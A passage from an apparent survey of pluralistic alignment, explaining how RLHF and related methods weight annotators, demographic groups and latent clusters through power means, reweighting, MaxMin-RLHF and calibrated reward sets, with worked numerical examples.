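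Economists have faced this problem in experiments on generosity. Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2014), in *The Distributional Preferences of Americans*, used the weighted power mean to describe how people divide money between themselves and a stranger. Its parameters are the weight on oneself and the exponent. In the standard version, the stranger receives one dollar for each dollar given up. Someone who keeps $80 of $100 could have either an exponent of 0 and a weight of 0.8 on themselves, or an exponent of −1 and a weight of about 0.94.

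Fisman and colleagues therefore varied how much the stranger received for each token given up. If each token given up delivers two to the stranger, the person with an exponent of 0 still keeps 80 and the stranger gets 40, while the person with an exponent of −1 keeps 85 and the stranger gets 30. Each of 1,002 Americans made 50 such choices at randomly drawn rates, and the computer paid out one of them. These choices were enough to estimate both parameters separately for each person.

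Weights and inequality aversion turned out to be quite distinct. For 330 people, the data were consistent with equal weight on themselves and the stranger. Of these, 63 put significant emphasis on equalising the payoffs (a negative exponent p) and 120 on raising the total (a positive one), so people who agree on the weights can disagree sharply about p. The experiment used money, which has a natural zero and the same units for both people, an advantage that AI developers lack.

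Pardeshi and colleagues ask how much data an observer would need to recover p and the weights from a policymaker's past decisions, assuming that everyone's rewards under each option are known. The number of pairwise decisions needed grows with log d if the weights are known, where d is the number of people, and with d log d if they are not. For a large population, learning the weights as well as p therefore takes many more decisions than learning p alone.

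They tested an algorithm with the estimated rewards of 18 people involved in a food-donation service, but made up the policymaker's exponent p and weights so that they could check the answers. The estimates improved with more data and less noise. The estimate of p from pairwise decisions was less stable when the true value was −1.62 than when it was 1.62, possibly because changes in p affect the fit less when p is negative. If a policymaker follows the max-min objective, the weights have no effect on the decisions, so no number of decisions will reveal them.

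### Setting weights and exponents for several groups

In AI training, *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) lets both the weights and the exponent vary between groups. Each objective, such as harmlessness, helpfulness or humour, has a separate reward, and each group combines these rewards in a power mean with its own weights on the objectives and its own exponent p ≤ 1. A group that cares mainly about harmlessness gives it a high weight, and a group that wants to avoid doing badly on any objective uses a low p.

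A group is satisfied if its power mean reaches a chosen threshold c. Its shortfall d_n is the distance from the model's expected rewards to the nearest combination of rewards that would satisfy it. The training objective is to minimise

(ζ_1 d_1^(2q) + … + ζ_N d_N^(2q))^(1/q)

where ζ_n (zeta) is the weight of group n and q is at least 1. This is a power mean of squared shortfalls, so a higher q means more concern for the worst-served group. Xiong and Singh also offer a "consensus" objective, the distance to the nearest combination of rewards that satisfies every group at once, which needs no group weights.

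The algorithm turns either objective into a series of plain weighted averages. It finds the direction from the model's current average rewards to the target, uses that direction to weight the objectives, finds the best policy for the resulting average, and repeats. For a single group with p below 1, the weight on each objective is proportional to its marginal influence at the nearest satisfactory point. An objective on which the model does badly therefore gets more weight in the next round. At p = 1 with a high enough threshold, the weights stay the same in every round.

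Xiong and Singh prove that the trained policy approaches the best one as data and training rounds increase. Their bound on the remaining error grows as the smallest group weight shrinks, through the term (smallest ζ)^(−1/(2q)). For a weight of 0.01, this term is 10 at q = 1 and about 1.6 at q = 5, so here too the weights matter less as inequality aversion grows. But the part of the bound that depends on the number of rounds T shrinks only as T^(−1/(2q)). Halving it takes 4 times as many rounds at q = 1 and 1,024 times as many at q = 5.

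The experiments provide less information about group weights than the theory does. With p fixed at 0.5, Xiong and Singh varied the weights on two objectives from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1. For harmlessness and helpfulness, their method came closer to the target at every setting than two methods based on plain averages, and the largest gaps were mostly at lopsided weights. For harmlessness and humour, one of those two methods did about as well as theirs at three of the five settings. Under the max-min objective, their method achieved a higher minimum than *MaxMin-RLHF* for harmlessness and helpfulness, but a slightly lower one for harmlessness and humour (1.097 against 1.146).

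The tests with two groups used the consensus objective, so no experiment varied ζ or tested how much each group should count. The method takes p and c as given. It can estimate a group's weights on the objectives from how often the group names each one as the main difference between two answers. This estimate doesn't depend on p, but it assumes that people mention an objective in proportion to how much they want it to count.

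### Weight in the data and weight in the objective

Ordinary RLHF has no explicit weights, but a group that supplies more of the comparisons has more effect on the model. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a group's share of the data is not the same as its weight in the objective.

In their model, each answer has a list of numerical features, and a person's reward is a weighted sum of them. Choices between answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula. A person's welfare is the expected reward from the model's choices, compared with tossing a coin between the two answers. The developer wants to maximise the weighted average of everyone's welfare, which corresponds to p = 1. For a comparison z, write a_z for the difference between the two answers' features, μ_z for the share of recorded choices that favour the first answer, and θ for the trained model's weights on the features. RLHF training stops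 at the θ for which

average over the training data of (μ_z − σ(a_z · θ)) × a_z = 0

Under this first-order condition, each feature has the same average over the model's choices as over the annotators' choices. If users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contains, everyone's welfare is the same as if the system answered each question by copying the choice of one annotator drawn at random from those who labelled it. A group's chance of being copied is therefore its share of the data, regardless of how much it has at stake.

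For example, suppose 80 people prefer answer A to answer B by 0.5, and 20 people prefer B by 4. If the welfare weights are proportional to group size, B is better on average by 0.4. If each group's share of the data is also proportional to its size, the trained model chooses A 50.2% of the time. A model that followed the weighted average of the rewards would choose A only 40% of the time. RLHF would produce that result only if the smaller group supplied 37% of the comparisons. On another question, where the 80 prefer A by 2 and the 20 prefer B by 1, the smaller group would have to supply only 13%. The share of the data that matches a welfare weight of 0.2 therefore varies by question.

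Wojtowicz and colleagues also calculate how giving slightly more weight to one person's answers to one question affects welfare. The effect is the product of how far that person's choices differ from the model's on that question and how much a shift on that question matters for welfare. At the RLHF solution, these effects average to zero across the training data, but individual effects can be positive or negative. If the data weights are the best possible, each effect must be zero. If any are not zero, a developer can raise welfare by giving more weight to the sources with positive effects and less to those with negative effects.

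RLHF can reproduce the weighted average of rewards for any welfare weights if each person has the right share on each question. But to calculate those shares, the developer needs to know who made each choice and how strong each person's preferences are, and with that information the developer could combine the rewards directly. If every annotator has an equal share on every question, at most one set of feature weights can match the data exactly, and changing the mix of questions doesn't change those weights.

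The gap can be large even when each person has a 1/N share of the data and a welfare weight of 1/N. If annotators never choose by mistake, RLHF with equal shares amounts to copying the choice of a randomly drawn person on each question. In four datasets of real choices, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate that this loses 16% of the achievable average welfare for kidney allocation, 26% for language-model answers, 31% for food donations and 42% for trolley problems. The losses were larger where majorities were narrower.

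Some annotators also end up worse off than under a coin toss, both with RLHF and with the policy that maximises average welfare. A developer can prevent this by setting a floor for each person's welfare. The resulting policy maximises a weighted average in which person n has weight w_n + η_n, where η_n is positive only for people whose welfare is at the floor. Like a low p, the floor gives extra weight to people the system would otherwise serve badly, but it doesn't change anyone else's weight. In the language-model dataset, a small number of the 2,387 annotators accounted for most of the loss in average welfare.

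## Demographic groups as the units

Age, sex, race and political party are the easiest units for a developer to adopt. The evidence suggests that they help to correct an unbalanced sample and check a finished system, but that they capture little of what divides people.

Annotators can report these traits when they sign up, so the labels cost little to collect. Some of the traits are also covered by discrimination law. US federal law, for example, forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex or religion, though not by political party. A company that may have to answer for a gap between two groups has a reason to measure it, even if the members of each group have little else in common. Governments also publish how many people belong to each group, so a developer can find out who is missing from a sample.

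### Reweighting a sample to match a census

Suppose 80 of 100 annotators are under 50 and 20 are 50 or older, but in the census 60% of adults are under 50 and 40% are 50 or older. The developer gives each younger annotator a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and each older one a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. If policy A gives the younger annotators a reward of 7 and the older ones 4, and policy B gives everyone 6, A wins in the raw sample by 6.4 to 6. After reweighting, A scores 5.8 and B wins. Reweighting thus weights each group by its share of the population, even when the sample has the wrong proportions.

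The correction makes the estimate noisier, because it relies more on fewer people. The effective sample size measures this loss of precision, and it equals the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 100²/125, so the 100 annotators give about as precise an estimate as 80 equally weighted ones would. Reweighting also assumes that the older people who signed up resemble those who didn't. If older people in general would get only 3 from policy A, its true score is 5.4.

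When several traits define the groups, the developer needs to know how the traits overlap. If half of a population is over 50 and half has a degree, multiplying the shares puts graduates over 50 at 25%. The true share might be 15%, because younger people are more likely to have a degree.

### Equal and proportional weights in Demographic Pluralism

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, multiply published population shares in this way to predict how a country will answer a survey question. The method always includes age and gender, and a language model selects whichever of education, religion and ethnicity are relevant to the question. The method then forms every combination of these traits and removes the implausible ones, which leaves 32 groups on average. For each group, a model generates a typical person and, usually, two or three different viewpoints. A language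 model then predicts the answers from each viewpoint, and the method averages the predictions within each group before combining the groups.

The main test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,088 survey questions with answers from 131 countries. The next table gives the distance between predicted and actual answers for four language models, where zero is a perfect match. The last column gives the results when the demographic groups are dropped but several viewpoints are kept.

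| Model | Proportional weights | Equal weights | Equal weights, one viewpoint per group | No groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.288 | 0.287 | 0.306 | 0.302 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.275 | 0.267 | 0.340 | 0.311 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.275 | 0.268 | 0.385 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.284 | 0.276 | 0.396 | 0.315 |

Equal weights beat proportional ones for every model, by 0.5% to 3%. They also did best overall on VITAL, a subset of questions about health and the environment. A scheme meant to favour small groups, with weights proportional to 1 minus the population share, scored almost the same as equal weights. This is unsurprising because with 32 groups its weights are nearly equal, at 2.9% for a group with a tenth of the population and 3.2% for one with a hundredth.

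This result does not support counting groups equally. A national survey is meant to count people, so accurate group predictions weighted by accurate population shares would reproduce its result exactly. Suppose 20% of people say yes in a group that makes up 90% of the population, and 80% say yes in the group that makes up the rest. The national figure is 26%, but equal weights would give 50%. Equal weights can come closer to the survey result than population weights only if the group predictions or the shares are wrong. Wu and colleagues find that predictions tend to be worse for groups with larger weights, although the correlation is weak (at most 0.14) and disappears in richer countries on GlobalOpinionQA. They also warn against treating equal weighting as a universal rule of fairness.

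Reducing each group to one viewpoint worsened results far more than changing the weights did. It increased the distance by 7% for Mistral-7B and by 27% to 44% for the other three models. For all four models, it was worse than dropping the demographic groups. Some of the loss may come from averaging fewer predictions, since each prediction tends to put most of its probability on a single answer. Mistral-7B did better on VITAL with one viewpoint per group, but on the broader test, a method built around demographic groups worked best when it allowed for disagreement within them.

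### How much disagreement the labels explain

Studies of human annotators also find that most disagreement lies within demographic groups. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten sets of ratings, such as how toxic or polite a text is. Facts about the annotators explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in each set. The highest figure came from a dataset that included annotators' attitudes and behaviour as well as their demographic traits. By comparison, facts of all three kinds explained 72% of the variance in how Americans said they voted for president in 2012.

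Much of the variance in ratings comes from the texts, and no label on a person could explain that part. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, separate it out by modeling each rating as an overall average plus an effect of the rater, an effect of the item and a remainder. The rater effect measures how strict someone is in general. Across eight safety datasets, adding demographic traits to the model reduced the variance in strictness between raters by an average of only 5.25%.

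Group averages can still differ. In the offensiveness ratings from Pei and Jurgens's (2023) *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Black annotators scored comments about 0.29 points higher on a five-point scale than White annotators did. But each of the 262 annotators rated about 50 comments, so one unusually strict person can look like 50 pieces of evidence about a group. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed the ratings, allowing for each annotator's own tendency to rate high or low. They found that no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself, either in these ratings or in a second dataset on hate speech.

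The ecological fallacy is inferring what an individual thinks from the average of their group. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group membership helps to predict individual judgements of toxicity. Their basic model had a separate output layer for each of 5,002 annotators. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, and a third assigned the annotators to groups at random. For women, the three versions had accuracy scores (F1, out of 100) of 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. No difference was statistically significant for groups based on gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

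The test was hard for demographic labels because the basic model had already learned from each annotator's own ratings. A follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), covers five tasks and 2,614 annotators, and also tests predictions for people whose ratings were not in the training data. Age, gender, race and education improved predictions for annotators who were in the training data, but an ID number improved them much more. For new annotators, the gain from the four traits was negligible. The gain for known annotators came mainly from those with a unique combination of traits, so the traits were probably working as another ID number.

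These results mean that a developer who trained a separate reward model for women or for people over 50 would still be pooling people who disagree. However, all these studies concern judgements of texts or images, and none measures how well a system serves anyone. Age might be a poor predictor of which comments offend someone but a much better predictor of whether they can use a medical chatbot. The small percentages are therefore a reason for caution about units built from annotators' ratings, but they do not show how other kinds of reward differ between groups.

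### Combinations of traits and particular questions

Grouping people by a single trait can also hide effects that appear when traits are combined. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed safety ratings from the DICES project, in which 252 people in the US and India judged 1,340 conversations with a chatbot. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone. But East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation as unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to express concern. Grouping raters by gender alone would average these opposite tendencies.

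Including combinations with race modestly raised the variance explained by the model's predictors, from 28.1% to 29.7%. Both figures cover the round of data collection as well as demographic traits, and the round was associated with the largest differences. Even with the combinations, demographic traits were still not a good description of individuals.

A developer can test whether a group's members agree with one another. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) define a group association index, which divides the agreement within a group by its agreement with outsiders. A value of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with one another. In image-safety ratings, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports a value of only 1.03 for Generation Z, but more agreement within most of the groups that combine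 Generation Z with an ethnicity. An average represents these narrower groups better, but finer groups soon have too few people. DICES has only 10 Indigenous raters, even before they are divided by age or gender.

The best partition may also depend on the question. In one DICES conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Among US raters, 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters called this unsafe. Averaging over many conversations on other subjects would shrink that gap.

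Annotators' politics matters more when the content is political. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), annotators labelled social media posts about US elections. The strongest association was between an annotator's ideology and the label "speculation", at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V). The figure for party was 0.17. Maurer and colleagues found that ideology also changes the effect of age on hate-speech ratings. Older people gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives but higher ratings among liberals, a difference that a partition by age alone would miss.

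But searching through many combinations makes false discoveries more likely. When Maurer and colleagues split the annotators of another dataset into two demographically similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. The important division may also not be demographic. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) attributes psychiatrists' disagreement about chatbot answers to their professional frameworks. A developer could instead infer clusters of people from their own answers.

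### Whose opinions reward models favour

Demographic groups can be useful for checking a reward model even if they are poor units for training one. Elle (2025) audited seven open-source reward models in *Reward Model Perspectives*. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a set of survey questions and converted the scores into probabilities. Elle then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 groups in OpinionQA, a dataset of US opinion surveys, and ranked the groups by how closely each model matched them.

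The groups' average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. The models matched people from the American South with less formal education best. They matched people with incomes below $30,000 relatively well and people with more extreme ideologies poorly. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.91 for income groups, 0.83 for parties and 0.8 for age groups, but only 0.42 for education and 0.3 for ethnicity. Instructing the models to take a group's point of view did not remove the biases.

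A model can match a group well without benefiting it. Halving all of a model's rewards leaves its ranking of answers unchanged but makes their probabilities more equal. A model with small differences between its rewards will therefore match groups whose members are evenly divided, even if it has no tendency to favour what they want. Elle's results show gaps that a developer should investigate, but finding out who benefits would require measuring how people fare with the language model trained on those rewards.

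### Inequality that group averages leave out

The share of variance that groups explain also determines how much inequality an objective can detect. If rewards have an average of μ and a variance of σ², and σ is small compared with μ, the power mean over persons is approximately

M_p ≈ μ − (1 − p) σ² / (2μ)

The second term is the penalty for inequality. If the units are groups with size-proportional weights and plain averages, the penalty shrinks in proportion to the share of the variance that lies between groups. With an average of 6, a standard deviation of 1.5 and p = −1, the score over persons is about 5.6. If demographic groups explained 5% of the variance in rewards, as they do for strictness, the score over groups would be about 5.98, because the penalty would omit the 95% of the variance that lies within groups.

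Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) brought a similar decomposition from economics into machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*. They studied algorithms that make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone is a good credit risk. They measured a person's benefit as 1 plus the prediction minus the truth, with yes as 1 and no as 0, so an undeserved yes is worth 2, a correct decision 1 and an undeserved no 0. One of their inequality indices, σ²/(2μ²) applied to these benefits, is the sum of a part between groups and a part within them.

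Reducing the between-group part of the index can increase the total. Suppose everyone in one group of ten gets a correct decision, while in a second group of ten, eight people get a correct decision and two get an undeserved no. The groups' average benefits are 1 and 0.8. The index is 0.056, of which 0.006 is between the groups. A developer could close the gap by changing the decision for two people in the second group from a correct no to an undeserved yes. The between-group part falls to zero, but the index rises to 0.1 because the second group now contains benefits of 0, 1 and 2.

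Speicher and colleagues demonstrated this conflict with classifiers trained to predict income from census records and reoffending from records of criminal defendants. Minimising only the inequality between groups could increase inequality within groups by more than it reduced inequality between them. The experiments measured the distribution of errors using a benefit formula the researchers chose, so they provide little evidence of how much the decisions mattered to the people concerned.

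IBM's AI Fairness 360, a software toolkit released the same year, includes both the total index and its between-group part. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), by Heidari and other colleagues, later proposed measuring welfare instead of inequality. A change can be worse by one measure and better by the other. In the example with two groups of ten, the change raises inequality but lowers nobody's benefit, and the power mean over persons at p = 1/2 rises from 0.81 to 0.89.

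## Annotator clusters found in preference data: MaxMin-RLHF

A developer can also group annotators by the answers they prefer, without any labels on the annotators, much as the deliberation tool Polis groups participants by their votes. *MaxMin-RLHF* introduced this approach to language-model training. It fits a reward model to each latent cluster of annotators and trains the language model for whichever cluster is worst served.

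### Sorting annotators by their choices

The developer picks the number of clusters and starts with one reward model for each. A version of expectation-maximisation then repeats two steps until the results settle. First, for each annotator, it multiplies the Bradley–Terry probabilities that each model gives to that person's choices, and assigns the annotator to the model with the highest product. For example, if one model gives an annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the products are 0.216 and 0.12, so the annotator joins the first model's cluster. Second, the algorithm refits each reward model to the choices of the annotators in its cluster.

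Each annotator belongs to exactly one cluster, even someone who agrees with one cluster about tone and with another about politics.

In each round of training, the algorithm estimates the average reward that the current policy gives each cluster, finds the lowest, and updates the policy to raise it, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. If a different cluster then has the lowest average reward, the next update tries to raise that cluster's reward.

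This procedure doesn't use cluster sizes, but it weights the clusters implicitly. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) shows that the max-min objective is equivalent to maximizing a weighted average of the clusters' rewards, with the weights chosen to make the highest achievable average as low as possible. The weights therefore depend on how the clusters' interests conflict.

They also warn that if one reward model scores every answer lower than the others do, the policy will largely follow that model alone. This can easily happen, because comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant, which can differ between clusters. To cancel the constant, they subtract β log E[e^(r/β)] from each reward r, where β is the strength of the penalty and E is the average over the earlier model's answers. The subtracted quantity is the best penalised score that a policy trained for that cluster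 alone could reach. The worst-served cluster is therefore now the one that falls furthest short of its own best score, which is not necessarily the one with the lowest reward.

### Why a single reward model fits small groups worse

A single reward model fits the pooled choices, so each group counts in proportion to its share of the data. Suppose a majority prefers answer A to answer B 90% of the time and a minority does so 20% of the time. If the majority supplies 80% of the data, the pooled rate is 76%, which is 14 points from the majority's rate and 56 from the minority's. If the majority supplies ten times as much data as the minority, the pooled rate is about 84%, and the distances are 6 and 64 points. With two groups, a group's distance from the pooled rate is the gap between the two groups' rates times 1 − η, where η is that group's share of the data.

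*MaxMin-RLHF* turns this into a lower bound on the distance between the parameters of the pooled reward model and those of a group's own model:

distance ≥ ε (1 − η) / (4D)

Here ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are. With two groups, it is the gap between their choice probabilities. D caps the size of the numerical features that describe an answer. The bound holds because changing the parameters by one unit can change a choice probability by at most 4D, so a large gap in choices requires a large gap in parameters. More data would not help, since the proof already assumes an unlimited amount.

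The bound rises only gradually as a group shrinks. When η falls from 1/2 to 1/11, 1 − η rises from 0.5 to 0.91. A second theorem extends the result to the trained policy, stating that the group's loss relative to its own best policy is at least proportional to ε(1 − η). The proof squares the earlier bound but not this factor, so it supports only the smaller quantity ε²(1 − η)². Under either bound, the minimum loss grows as the group's share falls.

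### Experiments with two simulated groups

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. In the simulated preference data, an 80% majority preferred positive reviews and a 20% minority preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. Max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences are compatible, so the experiment shows that pooling preferences can leave a minority's preference unmet even when meeting it would barely hurt the majority.

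The larger experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. Each of its three datasets had two groups with opposite instructions. In the first dataset, one group preferred answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. In the second, one group preferred concise answers and the other preferred very informative ones. In the third, one group preferred friendly answers and the other preferred unfriendly ones. Each dataset had 60 training users, 30 from each group, and 20 test users.

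MaxMin-RLHF measured the harm from pooling by varying the ratio of the two groups in the first dataset and testing how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices. The last two columns of the table combine the groups' accuracies, the first with equal weights and the second with weights that match the training ratio.

| Ratio | Majority | Minority | Equal weights | Proportional weights |
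|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

At 2:1, the model already predicts the minority's choices worse than chance. The overall accuracy that *MaxMin-RLHF* reports matches the equal-weights column, which falls steadily. With proportional weights, accuracy is slightly higher at 10:1 than at 1:1, so a developer who tested the reward model on a representative sample of users would not see that accuracy had dropped for the minority.

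In this setting, the clustering algorithm had placed every user in the correct cluster after its fourth iteration. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B, from each group's point of view. On the first dataset, the max-min model won 57.5% of comparisons for the first group and 60.0% for the second. The single-reward model trained at 10:1 won 55.1% and 45.1%. Its win rate for the minority was also below 50% on the other two datasets, while the max-min model's was about 56% on both.

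With 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the differences for the majority mean little. The drop for the minority is more convincing because it recurs in all three datasets. But the clustering step used equal numbers of users from each group, so the fairest comparison is with single-reward training at 1:1, which won 56.0% and 52.0% on the first dataset. Max-min has a much smaller advantage over that model. The groups' interests also conflicted less than their instructions suggest. If they had disagreed about every answer, their win rates for the max-min model would add up to 100%, but they add up to 117.5%.

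### Small clusters and scarce data

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested max-min training when the minority is small. They assumed the groups were known, so any loss came from the reward models, not the clustering. In a film-review task, the minority's average score was 0.673 when it supplied 20% of the data, 0.647 at 10% and 0.590 at 1%. Training with the true rewards gave 0.808. They estimate that a minority needs to supply about 20% of the data to come close to parity with the majority.

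Max-min training can only protect preferences that the reward models have learned. The error bound for a cluster's reward model shrinks with the square root of the amount of data from that cluster, so a cluster that supplies 1% of the data has a bound about ten times as wide as it would if it supplied all of it. Population share therefore affects the result even though it is not in the objective.

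Mukherjee and colleagues reduce the problem by learning a set of shared traits from everyone's choices, so that each group's own data only needs to show how much the group cares about each trait. This raises the minority's score at a 1% share from 0.590 to 0.687. Both groups in this task valued brevity, which suits the method. On school mathematics problems, where the majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted detailed ones, sharing traits helped at minority shares of 10% or less but did slightly worse than separate models at 15% and 20%.

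### Choosing the number of clusters

*MaxMin-RLHF* set the number of clusters to two, which was the true number. With real annotators, nobody knows in advance how many clusters there are, or whether distinct clusters exist.

Too few clusters can hide a badly served minority, like the 20 people in T in the earlier population of 100. Clustering uses the answers to all questions, so if T agrees with R on most other questions, an algorithm limited to two clusters may put them together. Max-min then chooses policy X, which gives T a reward of 2 and everyone else 8. With three clusters, T gets its own cluster and max-min chooses Y, which gives everyone 6.

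A fourth cluster might consist of two people from R who answered carelessly. Suppose the reward model fitted to their few choices wrongly assigns rewards of 3 to X, 2 to Y and 3.5 to a mediocre policy Z, which really gives everyone 4. The lowest rewards are now 2 for X, 2 for Y and 3.5 for Z, so max-min chooses Z, although all 100 people are better off with Y. A finite exponent limits the effect of this error. At p = −1, the power mean is higher for Y than for Z, at 5.77 versus 3.99 with size-proportional weights and 4 versus 3.86 if the four clusters have equal weights.

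Researchers usually choose the number of clusters by a statistical measure of fit. The elbow rule adds clusters until the fit levels off. *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (2026) uses it to settle on four groups among 5,000 people who ranked ten kinds of sushi, and warns that too many groups would capture random noise. Other methods infer the number along with the clusters. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026) uses one to find two clusters in film ratings from the website MovieLens, where a standard model gave a more ambiguous answer. But in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) got better results on MovieLens data with ten clusters than with one when training a model to predict the next film someone would watch. The useful number evidently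 depends on the task as well as the people.

The silhouette score, another common measure, compares how close each person is to their own cluster and to the nearest other cluster. It ranges from −1 to 1, with higher values for more distinct clusters. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to real annotators who had judged whether tweets were sexist. The paper described each annotator by three numbers: how often they said yes, how often they agreed with the majority, and how evenly their answers were split. For 348 English annotators, the best score was 0.43, with three clusters of 75, 224 and 49 people. No single demographic trait was significantly associated with the clusters.

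For 390 Spanish annotators, two clusters scored 0.465 and three scored 0.349. Mohammadi and colleagues chose three anyway, because one of the two clusters contained people who had called anywhere from 7% to 89% of tweets sexist. This was sensible, but it required a judgement about which differences matter, which the score doesn't measure. Each tweet had only six annotators, and each group of six saw a different batch of tweets, so some of the variation in how often annotators called tweets sexist may come from the tweets themselves.

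Training a separate model for each cluster can exaggerate the differences between clusters. In one English experiment, the strictest and most lenient clusters labeled 63.5% and 21.5% of tweets sexist. After preference training only on tweets where the clusters disagreed, their models labeled 95.3% and 1.5% sexist. Adding tweets where the clusters agreed corrected this. A max-min objective that used the uncorrected models would balance positions more extreme than the clusters' own.

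Clustering can find the correct number of groups and still put raters in the wrong ones. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in three equal groups that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score correctly gave three, but the score was only 0.199. The adjusted Rand index between the clusters and the true groups was 0.443, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random assignment scores about 0.

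None of these measures shows whether merging two clusters would change the winning policy. A developer can test that by repeating the max-min comparison with different numbers of clusters.

### How many comparisons each annotator must make

Clustering is possible only if the data record who made each choice and the same people answer repeatedly. With one choice per person, a group of indifferent people can look the same as a group evenly split between opposite views. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that repeated answers from the same annotator can separate lasting disagreement from noise. If everyone were asked the same question twice, each person's two answers would match half of the time under random choice and every time under fixed preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators,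 a broad class of statistical methods cannot reliably estimate how much their rewards vary.

The number of answers needed to assign an annotator to a cluster depends on how informative the answers are. Suppose the two clusters' reward models are already known, and each annotator picks their own cluster's answer 70% of the time on questions where the clusters disagree. Assigning annotators to the cluster that matches most of their answers to these questions is wrong 30% of the time after one question, 16% after five, 8% after 11 and about 3% after 21. Questions on which the clusters agree don't help, so if the clusters disagree on one question in five, 11 useful answers require about 55 comparisons. The task is harder in practice because the algorithm also has to learn the reward models from the same data.

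Few people who rate chatbots answer that many questions. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) point out that an early dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. They studied a different goal, ranking chatbots by their average value to users, and didn't assume that users form clusters. For this goal, each user must compare the same pair on the same task a number of times that grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average value between two chatbots. A simple method needs far more repetitions when Δ is small, because its number grows with 1/Δ². One of their algorithms needs only a constant number per user and task on average, though it must sometimes ask for more.

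Personal reward models can need less data if people share underlying traits. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) cites evidence that ten comparisons can be enough to fit a new person to a set of traits learned from others. Developers can also ask for more than a choice between two answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work that uses three-way feedback because two-way choices can leave subpopulations impossible to tell apart.

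### Reward functions in place of groups

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) learn a small set of reward functions instead of assigning people to clusters. They argue that people's preferences change with context, so someone may not belong to the same group on every question. Each function has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score the first answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For example, if 70% of annotators prefer A to B, the functions that score A higher must have a total weight of 0.7.

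The unit here is a reward function, which represents a coherent point of view but not any particular people. An annotator may agree with one function about medical advice and another about jokes. The weights are similar to size-proportional weights because they reproduce how many people hold each preference.

The method needs several annotators for each pair of answers, but not their identities. It trains one reward function at a time to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, then readjusts all the weights. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues tested it on four datasets, three with human annotators and one with simulated preferences. For a pair that splits annotators 70 to 30, a single reward function that ranks the majority's choice higher has a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. In many cases, two to four functions had a lower average error on new prompts than the best possible single function,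 and improvements levelled off at about six. In theory, the number of functions needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

But a calibrated set does not reveal the actual groups, so a developer could make a mistake by using its functions as the units in a max-min objective. In the earlier example with three answers, half of the population ranked them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so the population split evenly on every pair of answers. It would also split evenly if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Either set of two rankings, with weights of 1/2, is therefore perfectly calibrated to both populations. If first, second and third place are again worth 1, 1/2 and 0, max-min chooses B with the first set and A with the second. If the developer learned the wrong set, max-min would choose an answer that half of the people like least.

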